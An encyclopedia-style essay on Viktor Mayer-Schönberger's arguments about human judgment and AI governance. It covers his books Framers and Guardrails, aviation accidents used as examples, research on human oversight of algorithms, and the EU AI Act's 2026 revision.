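# Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's skepticism of technical solutions in AI governance

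## Origins of the view and the argument of Framers, 2009 to 2021

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger (born 1966) is an Austrian legal scholar and professor of internet governance and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. He studies how societies use information. Since 2021 he has argued, in books and essays with several co-authors, that technical fixes and automated decisions cannot replace human judgment or the choices that institutions have to make, and he has applied this argument to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He has experience building technical fixes himself. In 1986 he founded Ikarus Software and developed Virus Utilities, one of Austria's best-selling software products. He then earned law degrees at Salzburg and Harvard, taught for ten years at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and for three in Singapore, and moved to Oxford. He also served on the Digital Council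 that advised Angela Merkel's government in Germany.

Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating social or political problems as technical ones that a tool can solve. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the shorter word "solutionism" in a 2013 book. *Silicon Valley's 'solutionism' issues appear to be scaling* (Howard, 2014) reported that the book attacked solutionism as a dangerous ideology pervading Silicon Valley. The web page *Technological solutionism* reproduces Morozov's definition of it as the "temptation of the digital age to fix everything" by measuring, tracking or gamifying behaviour. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, argues that techno-solutionism is strong because it is presented as the only viable path.

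Mayer-Schönberger does not use the word "techno-solutionism" in his main interviews about *Framers*, the 2021 book in which he set out his view of human and machine decisions. He and his co-authors write instead of "hyper-rationalists", who "are tempted to bypass human framing for artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schleicher's 2021 review of the book). The label "critic of techno-solutionism" comes from other people. It fits as long as it does not imply that he is hostile to technology, since his earlier books make plain that he is not.

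*Delete* (2009) is about the disappearance of forgetting. For most of history, people forgot by default and had to make an effort to remember. Cheap digital storage reversed this, so an embarrassing photograph could remain available for the rest of its owner's life. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that anyone saving personal information should set an expiry date, on which software would erase the information. A critic of solutionism could fairly object that this remedy is partly technical, but the software only carries out a decision that a person has already had to stop and make.

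*Big Data* (2013), which he wrote with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, is more enthusiastic. They argued that with enough data, a correlation often predicts well enough even when nobody knows its cause. They also warned against trusting numbers too far and against punishing people for acts that an algorithm merely predicts. Many readers noticed the enthusiasm more than the warnings. On the Institute for New Economic Thinking's podcast *Framers*, Cukier recalled that critics had called the pair evangelists and accused them of giving up on causality. They answered that they had always assumed data sits inside a model. By the end of the decade they worried that people would give AI too much authority, and Cukier summed up the next book as "before there's a model, there's a mental model."

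### How framing works

In *Framers* (2021), Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt, a professor of management science at the Berlin business school ESMT, argue that the quality of a decision depends first on which options a person sees. Behavioural economists had spent decades cataloguing the biases that distort people's choices, but someone who chooses flawlessly between two bad options still ends up with a bad one. The options a person sees depend on their frame, the mental model they use to pick out what matters in a situation. At *Framing Decisions* (2021), a Berkman Klein Center panel on the book, Mayer-Schönberger gave the example of a forest. A timber investor sees profit in it and an environmental activist sees nature to protect, so they have different options.

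*Excerpt of Framers, a new book on the power of mental models* (2021) defines framing as the deliberate use of a mental model to find options before deciding, and describes it as a skill that people can train. This differs from the "framing effect" of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that describing the same outcomes in different words changes people's choices, and who treated this as a flaw in reasoning.

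Framing has three parts: causal reasoning, counterfactuals and constraints. Causal reasoning lets people apply a lesson from one case to another. A dog that gets a treat for giving its paw will give its paw again, Mayer-Schönberger told Andy Fitch in *The Framing Phase*, but it will never step back and wonder how else it might be cute. Counterfactuals are what-if questions about a world that does not exist yet. Constraints keep those questions useful. *Framers* recommends small changes over large ones, and changes that people can bring about.

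Mayer-Schönberger illustrates the last two parts with a riddle, which he leaves unsolved. The task is to measure four quarts using unlimited water and two unmarked pitchers, one holding five quarts and the other three. One solution starts by filling the large pitcher and using it to fill the small one, which leaves two quarts in the large one. The next step is to empty the small pitcher, pour the two quarts into it and refill the large one. The small pitcher now has room for one more quart, so topping it up from the large pitcher leaves four quarts in the large one. The solver has to imagine what each move would do, and the constraints, such as the lack of markings, rule out most of the moves that come to mind. The riddle is weak evidence that humans are unique, though, because the two pitchers have only 24 possible states in whole quarts, and a short program that tries every legal move finds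 the answer at once. If people have an advantage, it must be in problems where nobody can list the moves in advance.

Framers illustrates the loosening of constraints with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. When the Americans discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy's military advisers suggested invasion or bombardment. Both options assumed that the United States had to destroy the missiles. Kennedy's staff loosened that constraint. The missiles still needed fuel, supplies and crews, so a blockade could keep them from becoming operational, which might be enough. The staff also looked for a concession that would let the Soviets save face, and realised that the American missiles in Turkey offered little strategic advantage. Their general picture of the conflict stayed the same, but they had more options. This is a single case whose outcome was already known, so it illustrates the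 method but doesn't show how often it works.

Loosening a constraint is still framing, as when Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest in 1978 without bottled oxygen by going up and down so fast that the lack of it mattered less. Mayer-Schönberger praised them in a joint interview, Haufe New Management's *We see the forest, not just the trees*. Reframing means switching to a different model because the old one no longer fits. His example is the chemist Otto Hahn, who bombarded uranium with neutrons and could not explain the result. Hahn wrote to the physicist Lise Meitner, who recognised it as nuclear fission. A person can reframe by using a model they already know, borrowing one from another field or, if neither works, inventing one. He advises reframing seldom, because most attempts fail and practice does not help much. People do get better at framing with practice, such as when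 they read a novel and guess at the next chapter.

*Framers* advises people to keep to the frame they have, but wants society to hold many different frames as insurance against change. Mayer-Schönberger borrows an image from the social scientist Scott Page, in which a climber on a summit cannot tell whether another peak in the range is higher, and comparing notes with people on other summits is quicker than climbing them all. Maintaining many frames takes time and causes friction, which looks wasteful as long as nothing changes. When circumstances shift, a society with one frame discovers that it "had bet on one particular future trajectory". *Framers* therefore tolerates nearly every frame, even a flat Earth for someone measuring a garden, and rejects only the frame that denies all others a place. If Ifri is right about how techno-solutionism presents itself, techno-solutionism is such a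 frame.

### What the authors said machines could not do

The three authors differed in how strongly they stated the claim about machines. Mayer-Schönberger's version in 2021 was limited in time. He told Fitch that machines might eventually choose between two given options more rationally than people do, but that the human strength lies in finding good options fast, and "Computers still can't do that." He expected this to secure people a central place "for the foreseeable future". He went further in a 2022 interview with Haufe New Management, saying that AI predicts by extrapolating from the past, so it fails when the future is fundamentally different. Machines can run through variations of constraints, he said, but "they lack the ability to dream purposefully", an ability that cuts countless options down to a few. Cukier made the same point with numbers, saying that a computer can produce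 half a trillion counterfactuals in thirty seconds, but not the meaningful ones in time. De Véricourt was the most categorical. In an article that ESMT Berlin carries under the title *To win with AI, focus on our humanity*, he wrote that AI "cannot concoct mental models nor think in counterfactuals", and can neither generalise nor explain.

Mayer-Schönberger's main example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. People called its play creative, but he thought it merely sampled moves systematically, without understanding what it was doing. That description was questionable even then, because AlphaZero was good at narrowing countless options to a few, though only in chess. Its neural network had learned which moves were worth examining, so it looked at roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the conventional chess engine it beat.

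De Véricourt's favourite case was the antibiotic halicin. Researchers at MIT trained a model on more than 2,300 compounds and used it to screen thousands of other molecules. The model picked out halicin, which killed 35 drug-resistant bacteria by stopping them from storing energy, a mechanism new to antibiotics. De Véricourt credited the researchers with the discovery, though newspapers had credited AI. Drug hunters usually look for molecules that resemble known antibiotics, but the MIT group asked only whether a substance kills bacteria and chose its databases to suit that question. He made the same argument about OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2, which beat the best human players in 2019, because people had written by hand the rewards from which the bots learned.

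This is fair as history, but the argument could be made about any AI success. Some person always sets the question or builds the machine, so a reader looking for a human framer can always find one. Critics of the book did not pursue this objection, although Morgan (2022), in *In the frame?*, came close when he described a "roll call of great thinkers or innovators, re-defined as 'framers'". Testing the claim requires separating the problem, the approach and the key idea, and asking where each came from.

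### Two mathematical results of 2026

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. A suitably rescaled grid gives more, and its count eventually passes any fixed multiple of n, though it grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the count never exceeds n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) unit pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then refined the argument to reach δ = 0.014.

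OpenAI's staff gave the model the problem as one of a collection of Erdős problems. Nobody had built the model specifically for mathematics or given it a strategy for this problem. It produced the proof in one go, according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, in which nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked, simplified and discussed the result.

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Adding a number of absolute value 1 to any point gives another point exactly one unit away. Mathematicians had already counted such numbers within a single number system. By their account, the model's new step was to use an endless sequence of ever larger systems. Suppose, to simplify, that a system of size f gives about B^f points, each with about c^f partners one unit away, where c is greater than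 1. The number of pairs is then about (cB)^f. If n is the number of points, this equals n^(1 + log c / log B), and the exponent stays above 1 by the same amount as f grows. The difficulty is keeping B and c constant as f increases, and for that the model relied on a theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s.

The ideas the model combined came from people, and Alon and colleagues point out that others had thought of using number systems like these. They also found the model's argument more complicated than it needed to be. But perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, and the model's written reasoning includes a step they had not taken. It raises the possibility that the enormous size of these systems, which looks like an annoyance, might be a source of counterexamples, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." By the standards of *Framers*, that is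 a what-if question within constraints. The model also borrowed from another field, which Hahn had needed Meitner to do, since the question belongs to geometry and the answer came from algebraic number theory.

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list computed by polynomials. According to the Jacobian conjecture, any such map that is reversible near every point is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), and Terence Tao worked through it on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Checking the counterexample takes only a few lines, because the map sends three different points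 to the same place and so cannot be reversed. Finding it is much harder, because 1,299 coefficients have to cancel and a map of this degree consists of three polynomials with only 120 adjustable coefficients each. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find one. The discovery does not fit Mayer-Schönberger's picture of machines stumbling on a good solution by chance, "maybe 1,000 years too late".

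Credit is harder to divide here than in the unit distance case. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with "work leading to the map", which leaves open how much of the approach Alpöge supplied. People worked out the explanation afterwards. Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic, an elementary operation. A typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation at all. They could account for the terms in the formula but not for the coefficients. This episode gives some support to de Véricourt's remark that AI cannot explain, though the unit distance proof gives hardly any.

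### Capability and authority

*Framers* makes a claim about capability, that machines cannot frame, and a claim about authority, that people should choose the frame. The mathematical results refute the unqualified version of the capability claim. They also show that Mayer-Schönberger's more careful version no longer holds, at least for mathematics. A proof is either right or wrong, whereas Kennedy's advisers had no way of checking their options beforehand. That difference is a good reason for caution about diplomacy, but it does not save the book's claim, which was illustrated with aircraft, X-rays and antibiotics and made no exception for science. The two cases do not show that machines can pose new problems. The Kirkus review of *Framers* quotes the book's line that "framers pose questions never before voiced", and people had voiced both of these questions decades earlier.

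The claim about authority is of a different kind, and no theorem can refute it. At the Berkman Klein Center, Mayer-Schönberger explained it with smartphone cameras, which alter every picture according to somebody's idea of a nicer photograph. Such software applies a mental model, and he said "it is incumbent on us" to pick which one. He also described a surgeon in Boston who rehearses brain operations on a computer model to explore what might happen. Technology used this way widens what a person can imagine, but he called it "terribly limiting" when it imposes a mental model on people. OpenAI's staff described much the same division of labour at the end of their announcement, writing, "People choose the problems that matter".

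Still, the two claims were never quite separate. In 2021 Mayer-Schönberger told Fitch that skill at finding options "guarantees" people their central place, but that guarantee no longer holds once machines have the skill too. The authority claim then has to rest on the argument for many frames. That argument is still strong, and better machines may even strengthen it, because if everyone takes their options from the same few excellent systems, a society can end up with a single frame that no one chose.

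It also raises the question of who "we" are, which the panel's guests addressed immediately. Sabelo Mhlambi, who works on African ethics and technology, asked what happens when powerful interests prevent a society from choosing the right frame. Malavika Jayaram, who directs the Digital Asia Hub, said that people in developing countries always have to ask whether a frame is their own or one that an outsider such as the World Bank has imposed. Mayer-Schönberger replied that those who want change must be persuasive and persistent, and should at times throw sand into the machine. This is a weak answer to Mhlambi, because people who benefit from a frame have little reason to let others persuade them to give it up.

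He did better on privacy, his old subject. European law gives individuals rights over their data, but he said that expecting one person to take on Facebook or Google is like Marie Antoinette recommending cake. People need conditions in which they can use their rights, and he admitted that with age he had become less and less convinced that individuals would take care of the problem. Urs Gasser, who chaired the panel and later co-wrote his next book, had just told him that policy and institutions were "less prominent as a theme" in *Framers* than Gasser had expected.

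## The argument of Guardrails, 2024

*Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI* (2024) is about policy and institutions. Gasser wrote it with Mayer-Schönberger after moving to the Technical University of Munich as professor of public policy. They use "guardrails" to mean all the ways society shapes individuals' decisions. Examples include disclosure laws, nutrition labels, emergency checklists, the custom of declaring conflicts of interest in scientific papers, IKEA's assembly instructions and the collision warning systems in airliners. Like the rail beside a road, a guardrail marks a limit that a determined person can still cross.

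In the AI industry, "guardrails" usually refers more narrowly to the rules that make a chatbot less likely to produce false or offensive text. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, who reviewed the book for *Science*, had expected it to be at least partly about those rules. In a blog post titled *Guardrails*, Bryson (2024) explained that the book is not about them, though she thought the two kinds of guardrails were related, since a chatbot's guardrails also nudge it without guaranteeing success.

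The wide definition serves an argument about what to regulate. In the 1990s people argued about networks, such as who owned the routers and the important domain names, and later about who may collect and use data. According to the book summary in The GovLab's *EVENT ANNOUNCEMENT* (2024), Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger consider a focus on data "mistaken, or at least dangerously incomplete" in the age of AI. The promise of AI is better decisions, and the more people learn about their own cognitive flaws, the more they want to delegate. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger therefore want society to govern decisions, including how much of a decision people hand to a machine. But a lawmaker can't choose between a statute and the instructions for a sofa bed by using a concept that covers both, so the book depends on its principles for good guardrails.

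### The collision over Überlingen

The book opens on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner was flying west over southern Germany with 69 people on board, including dozens of children from the Russian city of Ufa travelling to Spain on holiday. A Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was flying north at the same altitude. One controller in Zurich, working alone and moving between two screens, was responsible for both planes. Maintenance had shut down his main telephone line, so when a colleague in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him, the calls failed.

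Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and works out which should climb and which should descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, reconstructs the collision. The controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew began to do so, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, and the instructor on board replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction and told the crew the other aircraft was on their right, when it was coming from the left. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS order, killing all 71 people on board.

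Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger tell this as the choice of one captain, Alexander Gross, who did not know whether to trust the human or the machine. According to the inquiry, he did not make the decision alone. The captain at the controls was flying under supervision, and the instructor beside him, whom the BFU regarded as the pilot in command, told him to descend. The crew also had guidance from the Tupolev's manual. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, quotes the manual as describing controllers' instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first, so each crew did what its own training required.

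In October 2002 the BFU recommended that TCAS orders take priority over controllers, and pilots must now follow them at once. The case therefore seems to favour automation, and *Guardrails* acknowledges this before calling a general strategy of following machines "deeply flawed". It argues that a guardrail's value depends on the principles behind its design and the kind of decision it makes possible, and little on whether it is technical or social.

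The inquiry supports them on the first point. TCAS gave the two crews compatible orders, and the contradiction lay in the human rules about when to obey it. One crew followed its order and died anyway, because the system protects nobody unless both crews comply. But the remedy is awkward for anyone who values individual discretion, because the Tupolev pilots' freedom to choose was itself a hazard when they had half a minute left and the other crew was relying on them to climb. People still exercise judgment under the new rule, but they do it beforehand, when they write the procedure and train pilots to follow it.

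### Three principles and a call for restraint

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want guardrails to empower individuals, to have social roots and to encourage learning. Empowerment means helping people decide better, so that neither a machine nor the collective second-guesses what is good for them. In a talk summarised by Janus Boye, who runs a network for digital professionals, Mayer-Schönberger mentioned consumer laws that let a buyer reverse a purchase. Under such laws, the buyer makes the choice and can correct it.

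A guardrail is socially anchored if it grows out of discussion among the people it affects and if people also help enforce it. One of the book's cases is Wikipedia, whose volunteers make their own rules and argue about them at length. They took the question of whether to write "the Beatles" or "The Beatles" to formal mediation. Bryson treats social anchoring as a demand for legitimacy. Like Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, she dislikes limits that companies, and sometimes governments, write into inflexible software.

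On learning, Guardrails draws on the Rule of Saint Benedict, the sixth-century code for monasteries, which invites anyone who dislikes one of its arrangements to come up with a better one. Mayer-Schönberger adds that learning requires transparency, because people can't learn from failures they never see. Aviation is good at learning from failures by most standards, but the Überlingen collision shows how slow it can be. In January 2001, a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The plane's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told it to climb, but the crew obeyed the controller. The 747 came very close to another airliner that was following its own TCAS order, and the evasive manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. According to the FAA, the Japanese investigators' advice always to follow TCAS did not go to the international aviation authority until a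 few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

The call for self-restraint deals with a problem that the principles create. The authors borrow a distinction from the historian of science Lorraine Daston, who separates thin rules, which are brief and ignore context, from thick ones, which cover many cases and exceptions. Only thin rules translate easily into software. The authors prefer thick ones, because a suitable decision depends on the situation, but a thick rule can grow until anybody can claim an exception. They therefore ask those who make and apply rules to hold back, as judges do when they decline to use all the power they have. (The GovLab's summary counts four principles, presumably including this one.)

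Guardrails also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated his early-warning system's report of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. His distrust of the machine may have prevented a nuclear war, whereas the Tupolev's crew died after disregarding one. Self-restraint gives people no way to tell which of these situations they are in. Petrov, however, had a reason to doubt the report, because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles.

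### Bias and the uses of technology

*Guardrails* devotes a chapter to why AI can't be expected to cure human prejudice, which is one of the strongest arguments for letting machines decide. Franklin Berkey's (2024) review retells the book's case of a Black couple with six-figure salaries and very good credit whose mortgage application a lender rejected. The lender denied that race played a part, and the couple eventually got the loan. A study of such decisions found lenders 80% more likely to turn down Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The book explains this as "bias in, bias out": a system trained on past decisions absorbs the prejudice in them. As machines make more of the decisions in its training data, the system begins to learn from itself, which magnifies the bias. It also tends to overlook unusual cases and minorities. People are biased too, but they can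 recognise a prejudice and try to overcome it.

The mechanism is real, but the mortgage figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. Credit scores, underwriting software and loan officers all contribute to a rejection, so the 80% figure describes the whole process. The Kirkus review of *Guardrails* goes too far in reporting that an algorithm rejected applications because the applicants were Black. The argument also doesn't show that people decide more fairly without software, since a lender that switched it off would rely on the kind of human judgment that produced the biased data.

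A later chapter calls technology "neither anathema nor a panacea". One of its favourable examples is Creative Commons, a system of standard licences that authors and artists use to let others reuse their work. Each licence has a machine-readable version, so search engines can find material that is free to use. The technology spreads a choice the author has already made, much like the expiry dates Mayer-Schönberger proposed in *Delete*.

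*Guardrails* is more doubtful about using AI to filter out misinformation. Software has trouble with context and changing social norms, and Berkey notes that Facebook had to supplement its systems with 15,000 human moderators. That objection may weaken as the software improves. The book also objects that people who rely on a filter get less practice in judging what is true, which would apply even if the software made no mistakes. Elizabeth DeNoma's review, also titled *Guardrails*, quotes the book's warning that society could "shed resilience and the capacity to adapt". Fuxreiter (2024), in *Book review*, reports that the book also applies Mayer-Schönberger's older objection, that AI extrapolates from the past, to the filtering of misinformation.

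### The right to override, and the skill to use it

Mayer-Schönberger thinks people should always be able to decide against a guideline. In the talk that Boye summarised, Mayer-Schönberger's example of a bad guardrail was a chip that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit, because it takes the decision away from the driver. He prefers measures that guide drivers but leave the choice to them.

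The speeding example is less persuasive than the principle, because a speeding driver also endangers people who had no say in the choice, and society often removes options for that reason. In the same talk he mentioned anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the brakes whether or not the driver would have done so. Hardly anyone resents them, presumably because they help drivers do what they are trying to do. A speed limiter protects other people on the road by going against the driver's wishes. Whether it should allow an override depends on how often drivers have a good reason to speed, compared with how often they merely want to.

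An override is also useless to someone who no longer knows when to use it. Mayer-Schönberger fears that people who supervise AI will stop questioning it and just press the button. His example, as Boye recounts it, was a Korean airliner that crashed "on autoland" because its pilots had unlearned how to land manually. He almost certainly meant Asiana Airlines flight 214, which struck a seawall at San Francisco airport on 6 July 2013, killing three passengers.

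According to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the American accident investigators' report, the pilots were landing the plane themselves and began their visual approach too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the plane climb instead, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle into a mode that no longer maintained speed, which he was relying on it to do. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The plane became slow and low, and by the time the crew tried to abort the landing, below 100 feet, it could no longer climb away.

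Part of his point holds. The airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and the NTSB investigators' presentation described the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". He had never made a visual approach outside the simulator without a glideslope, the radio signal that shows the correct angle of descent. Witnesses at a hearing covered in ABC News' *Asiana Crash Hearing Highlights Pilots' Dependency on Automation* (2013) said that pilots in general had come to depend on automation at the expense of manual skill. But the investigators also blamed fatigue, weak supervision by the instructor, and Boeing's inadequate description of the autothrottle. GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014) quotes the board's acting chairman, Chris Hart, as saying the crew had relied on systems "that they did not fully understand". More manual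 flying would help with lost skill, but it would do less for a pilot who is wrong about what the machine is controlling, which was the immediate problem at San Francisco.

### How well people oversee algorithms

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. A 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, recounted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), showed one way oversight fails. Participants judged pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. In some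 conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because they anchored on it.

The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who in 2024 pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI on their own, but adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was better. The experiments used systems that are now several years old.

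Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker supervisor does damage. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right, and a supervisor reverses ten of them at random. On average, nine of those ten were right and one was wrong, so the total falls from 90 to 82. Overrides improve the result only if more than half of them correct mistakes, which is hard when mistakes are rare and gets harder as the software improves. Real supervisors may do even worse than chance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of selective college admissions, cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. The admissions study also offers a test of oversight that doesn't require knowing which decisions were right. If the same applicant would get a different decision because the algorithm happened to produce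 a different score, the reviewer is passing on arbitrary variation that the review was meant to filter out.

The best recent evidence in favour of human judgment comes from child protection. In the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, sometimes with an algorithm's help and sometimes without. *Better Together?* reports that where staff had no access to the algorithm, the rate of investigation was 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Access made decisions more efficient and more equal. The combination also produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income than the algorithm would have produced alone. The researchers had to calculate that last comparison because the algorithm never made decisions by itself, and the apparent advantage in reducing health disparities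 was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment studied actual decisions at a working agency, and its result fits "neither anathema nor a panacea" better than the mortgage case does.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight that roughly explain how these cases differ. Overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Petrov met all four. The Tupolev's crew had the power and the right intentions but did not know that the Boeing was also descending. The tired Asiana crew did not know what the autothrottle was doing. A clerk who must approve hundreds of automated decisions a day has formal power but no time to use it, and the clerk's signature mainly reassures everyone else.

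Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's principles are compatible with all this but do not predict it. The case in *Guardrails*, like the claim about authority in *Framers*, has to rest less on accuracy than on agency and a society's ability to change course, which experiments like these do not measure.

### Principles without a blueprint

Reviewers liked the book's breadth. Bryson's review, *Governing society with flexible AI* (2024), was the most enthusiastic, and Princeton University Press quotes her as saying she had never met "so much clarity about the full context of governance". Kirkus found the book dense and academic, and warned that anyone hoping for a single model of regulation would be disappointed. Berkey, a family physician, also noted the lack of an ultimate answer, but was reassured that doctors' jobs are secure. The evidence on combining people with AI gives little support for that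 conclusion.

*Guardrails* states in its first chapter that it aims to widen the range of guardrails people consider and help them choose among them, not to "offer a detailed blueprint". That is reasonable for a book that mainly criticizes society for turning to technical rules too quickly. It would also be odd to demand a fixed model from a book that argues rules should keep changing. But its principles can conflict, as empowerment and safety do in a cockpit with 36 seconds left, and the book needs some way of ranking them.

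Green's work suggests that one can be more specific without prescribing a universal model. He proposed that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before using the system. This would meet the demands for social roots and for learning, and it would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the employee who has to catch the mistakes.

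## The EU AI Act and the case for rules that learn, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the year *Guardrails* came out. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, sorts these risks into four levels. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, as well as safety components of products such as surgical robots. These systems are legal, but their providers face strict duties. Chatbots and some other systems are subject to disclosure rules, and most software carries no duty. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models that products like ChatGPT run on.

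Article 14, the human oversight rule, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

The Act also includes ways to correct its own rules. Each member state must take part in a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test new systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Under Article 112, the Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

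The first revision came much sooner. On 19 November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), as part of a larger package that also covered privacy law. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators split off the AI part and hurried it through so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old one arrived on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It changed the main dates as follows.

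| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A working sandbox for every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
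| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

In December 2026, the bans apply, as do the rules for chatbots and general-purpose models, but nobody yet has to comply with Article 14, whose wording is unchanged.

The official reason for the delay is that supporting measures were late. Firms had been waiting for the EU's harmonised technical standards because a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

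### Why the authors defend a patchwork

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger had set out their view of AI regulation before the dispute over the revision began. In *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, published in *Foreign Policy* on 16 September 2024, they defended letting countries regulate AI differently, "as long as regulators can learn from one another", in the words of the subtitle. They conceded that diverse rules raise transaction costs, but called the usual warning about those costs self-serving and "analytically flawed". The magazine's year-end selection, reposted as *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, summarises their argument that because nobody has yet clearly defined the goals of AI regulation, the world is still searching, and fragmentation helps the search. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also thought that the world lacked institutions to support regulatory experiments, and considered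 those founded at Bretton Woods ill-suited to the job.

*On the Shoulders of Others*, a paper by Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, makes a more precise case against early harmonisation. It argues that international uniformity is the right strategy when both the ends and the means of regulation are clear, because it then brings economies of scale. When they are unclear, uniformity risks "suboptimal regulatory lock-in", in which countries are stuck with a framework that pursues the wrong goal, uses inefficient means, or both. Suppose, to take an example not in the paper, that a treaty required a human signature on every automated loan decision. If Ben Green is right that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such rules demand, the treaty would pursue a sensible goal by poor means, and no country could drop the rule alone.

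Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger borrow their central contrast from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A company can succeed by making a familiar product more cheaply at scale, or by inventing a new one that people want even though it is expensive at first. Innovation is irregular and can't be produced on demand, so governments encourage it by allowing many attempts. In regulation, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger treat harmonisation as the strategy of scale and national variety as the strategy of invention.

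The analogy with markets is incomplete, because customers stop buying bad products, while a bad law can survive for decades. An example shows how much depends on the subtitle's condition. Suppose five jurisdictions each have an independent 30% chance of writing a good rule. If they harmonise on one rule, there is a 30% chance that all five have a good one. If each writes its own and ignores the others, on average 30% of them have a good one, which is no better. But the chance that at least one of the five finds a good rule is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the others can recognise that rule and copy it, diversity works much better than harmonisation. Nearly all the benefit comes from this recognising and copying, and by the authors' own account the institutions needed for it are missing.

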